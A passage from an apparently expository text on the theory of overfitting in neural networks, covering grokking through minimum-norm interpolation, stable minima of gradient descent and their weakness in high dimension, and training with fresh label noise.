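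The theorem is less convincing as an explanation of the image results. It gives an upper bound on the error, and it requires training examples to point in broadly similar directions if they share a class and broadly opposite directions if they don't. A flipped label would violate this requirement. In high dimension, the requirement is also met only when the noise is so weak that errors are extremely rare. In the example, a classifier that uses the misaligned average still places the class centre 19 standard deviations from the decision boundary, so over-alignment occurs in this model but cannot produce a six-point gap there.

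### When test error improves after an exact fit

In grokking, a network fits its training data early but predicts poorly on new data for a long time, then improves sharply while its training error stays near zero. Researchers first saw it in small networks trained on tasks such as modular arithmetic.

One cause is a slow move towards the minimum-norm fit. In the earlier linear example with x = (1, 2) and y = 5, gradient descent from (2, −1) quickly reaches the exact fit (3, 1). A small weight decay λ then slowly moves the weights along the line of exact fits towards the minimum-norm fit, (1, 2).

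Suppose (1, 2) is also the true weight vector and λ = 0.001. In continuous time, the training residual shrinks like e^(−5t), so it falls below 1% of its starting value within one unit of time. The part of the weights at right angles to x shrinks only like e^(−0.001t). With equal-variance inputs, the excess risk is therefore still close to 5 after the model has fitted the example, and it takes about 2,300 units of time to fall to 0.05.

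In this example the move helps only because the minimum-norm fit happens to be the true one. In *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation*, Kur, Rugina and colleagues (2026) studied how the benefit depends on the norm and the target. For linear regression with Gaussian inputs, they penalized the norm (Σ|θᵢ|^s)^(1/s) and lowered the penalty until the fit became exact. They compared the change in test error with the change in training error just before that point.

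| Target and labels | Norm | Effect of the last step to an exact fit |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, no noise, a critical sample size | s = 1 | Test error improves far faster than training error |
| Noisy labels | s = 1 | Test error gets worse |
| Very sparse, with or without noise, d much larger than n | s between 1 and 2 | Test error improves, more so for smaller s |
| Noisy labels | s = 2 | Test error gets worse |
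| Gaussian coefficients, no sparsity | s from 1 to just below 2 | Test error gets worse |

With noisy labels and sparse targets, the intermediate norms do well, as they did in Donhauser and colleagues' work. The last step also helps more when targets are sparser.

Kur and colleagues constructed an extreme case in which test error changes completely while training error stays at zero. The labels are noiseless, the dimension d is much larger than the sample size n, and the norm combines the sum of the absolute coefficients with the largest absolute coefficient. With a small change in the relative weight of these two terms, the minimum-norm exact fit goes from recovering the target to doing no better than always predicting zero.

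In diagonal networks with 2,000 examples and 10,000 coordinates, the late improvement was, as predicted, larger for sparser targets and for smaller starting weights, which push the network towards sparse solutions. In transformers trained on modular arithmetic, the late improvement was also larger when a smaller output scale strengthened feature learning.

The transformer result matches the theory only qualitatively, because the norm that the transformer's training minimises is unknown. The theory compares fits with different penalties instead of following one fit over time, so it does not predict how long the delay will last. It also does not cover nonlinear cases such as the XOR network, whose test error fell after it had fitted wrong labels.

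### Does gradient descent reach an exact fit at all?

Gradient flow takes infinitely small steps, but real training takes larger ones, which can prevent a network from fitting noise. Near a minimum where the loss has curvature h, a step of size η multiplies the distance from the minimum by |1 − ηh|. If h is above 2/η, this factor exceeds 1 and the weights move away. Gradient descent can therefore settle only at minima whose largest curvature is at most 2/η, which are called stable minima.

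Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, applied this to two-layer ReLU networks with a single input variable. They proved that for n evenly spaced inputs with purely random labels, gradient descent cannot settle on an exact fit unless the step size is at most of order 1/n², however wide the network is.

The n² comes from how sharply the fitted curve has to bend. Neighbouring inputs are about 1/n apart and their labels differ by about σ, so the curve has slopes of about σn. The slope changes by a similar amount at each of the n inputs, which makes the total bending about σn². At an exact fit, the largest curvature of the loss is at least one plus twice this total, with bends near the ends of the data weighted less. Ten times as many examples would require a step size a hundred times smaller.

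Theorems about the smallest-norm exact fit in one dimension may therefore describe a solution that ordinary gradient descent cannot converge to when n is large. The network it converges to instead does not interpolate the data, so none of the three regimes applies to it.

Such a network can still predict very well. Qiao and colleagues proved that if its training error is no higher than the true function's, its squared error away from the ends of the data falls like n^(−4/5), up to logarithmic factors. This is nearly the best possible rate for functions with limited total bending, and no kernel method can guarantee a rate this fast. They did not prove that gradient descent finds a solution with training error this low, but it did in their experiments over a wide range of step sizes. Steps that were too large made the fit too smooth and raised the error again.

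This protection weakens quickly as the number of input dimensions grows. In *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025) showed that, for inputs spread evenly over a ball, the gap between training and test error at stable minima still goes to zero as n grows, but in the worst case it shrinks no faster than n^(−2/(d+1)). For networks with small weights, such as those trained with weight decay, the gap shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4) in any dimension, up to logarithmic factors. In 19 dimensions, making the gap ten times smaller could take ten billion times as much data at stable minima, but about ten thousand times as much for small-weight networks.

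Stable minima lose their protection in high dimension because the curvature of the loss is an average over the training examples. A hidden unit that is active on only a few examples adds little to that curvature, even if its weights are large. In high dimension, most of a ball's volume lies near its surface, and a unit can pick out a few points in many different directions. If a unit is active only on inputs more than halfway from the centre to the surface in some direction, the limit on bending multiplies its contribution by about 0.125 in one dimension but only 0.0002 in ten.

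Liang and colleagues saw this in a network of 2,048 units trained on 512 noisy examples of a linear function in ten dimensions. With a large step size, each unit became active on at most about 10% of the examples but kept large weights. The mean squared error was 1.105, close to the noise variance of 1, compared with 0.055 for a smaller step size with weight decay. Large steps therefore cannot replace weight decay in this setting, although both favour smooth functions in one dimension.

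### Adding fresh label noise during training

Some training methods deliberately prevent an exact fit by randomly flipping some labels at every step. Huang and colleagues prove that this helps a convolutional network. Their proof relies on the signal patch appearing in every example, while each noise patch appears in only one. The flips therefore largely average out for the signal, which the network keeps learning, but flipping an example's label undoes part of what the network has memorised from that example's noise patch. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 images with added high-frequency noise, the advantage over standard training grew as the noise got stronger.

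Fresh label noise can also push a network out of lazy training. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, studied a network that computes Σⱼ aⱼ(wⱼ·x). If its prediction is too high by e, a gradient step of size η changes ‖wⱼ‖² − aⱼ² by

η²e²(aⱼ²‖x‖² − (wⱼ·x)²).

With the standard starting weights for lazy training, aⱼ is small and this change is usually negative, so the first-layer weights shrink. In ordinary training on labels that the network can fit, e goes to zero and the shrinking stops. Fresh noise keeps e away from zero, so the weights continue to shrink until the lazy approximation fails. They then turn towards the true weight vector. This effect is proportional to η², so it does not appear in gradient flow.

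Randomly changing labels at each training step improved the test accuracy of a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 by about 1.5 percentage points. The network also kept more of its accuracy when Zhang, Zhou and colleagues removed a large share of its weights.
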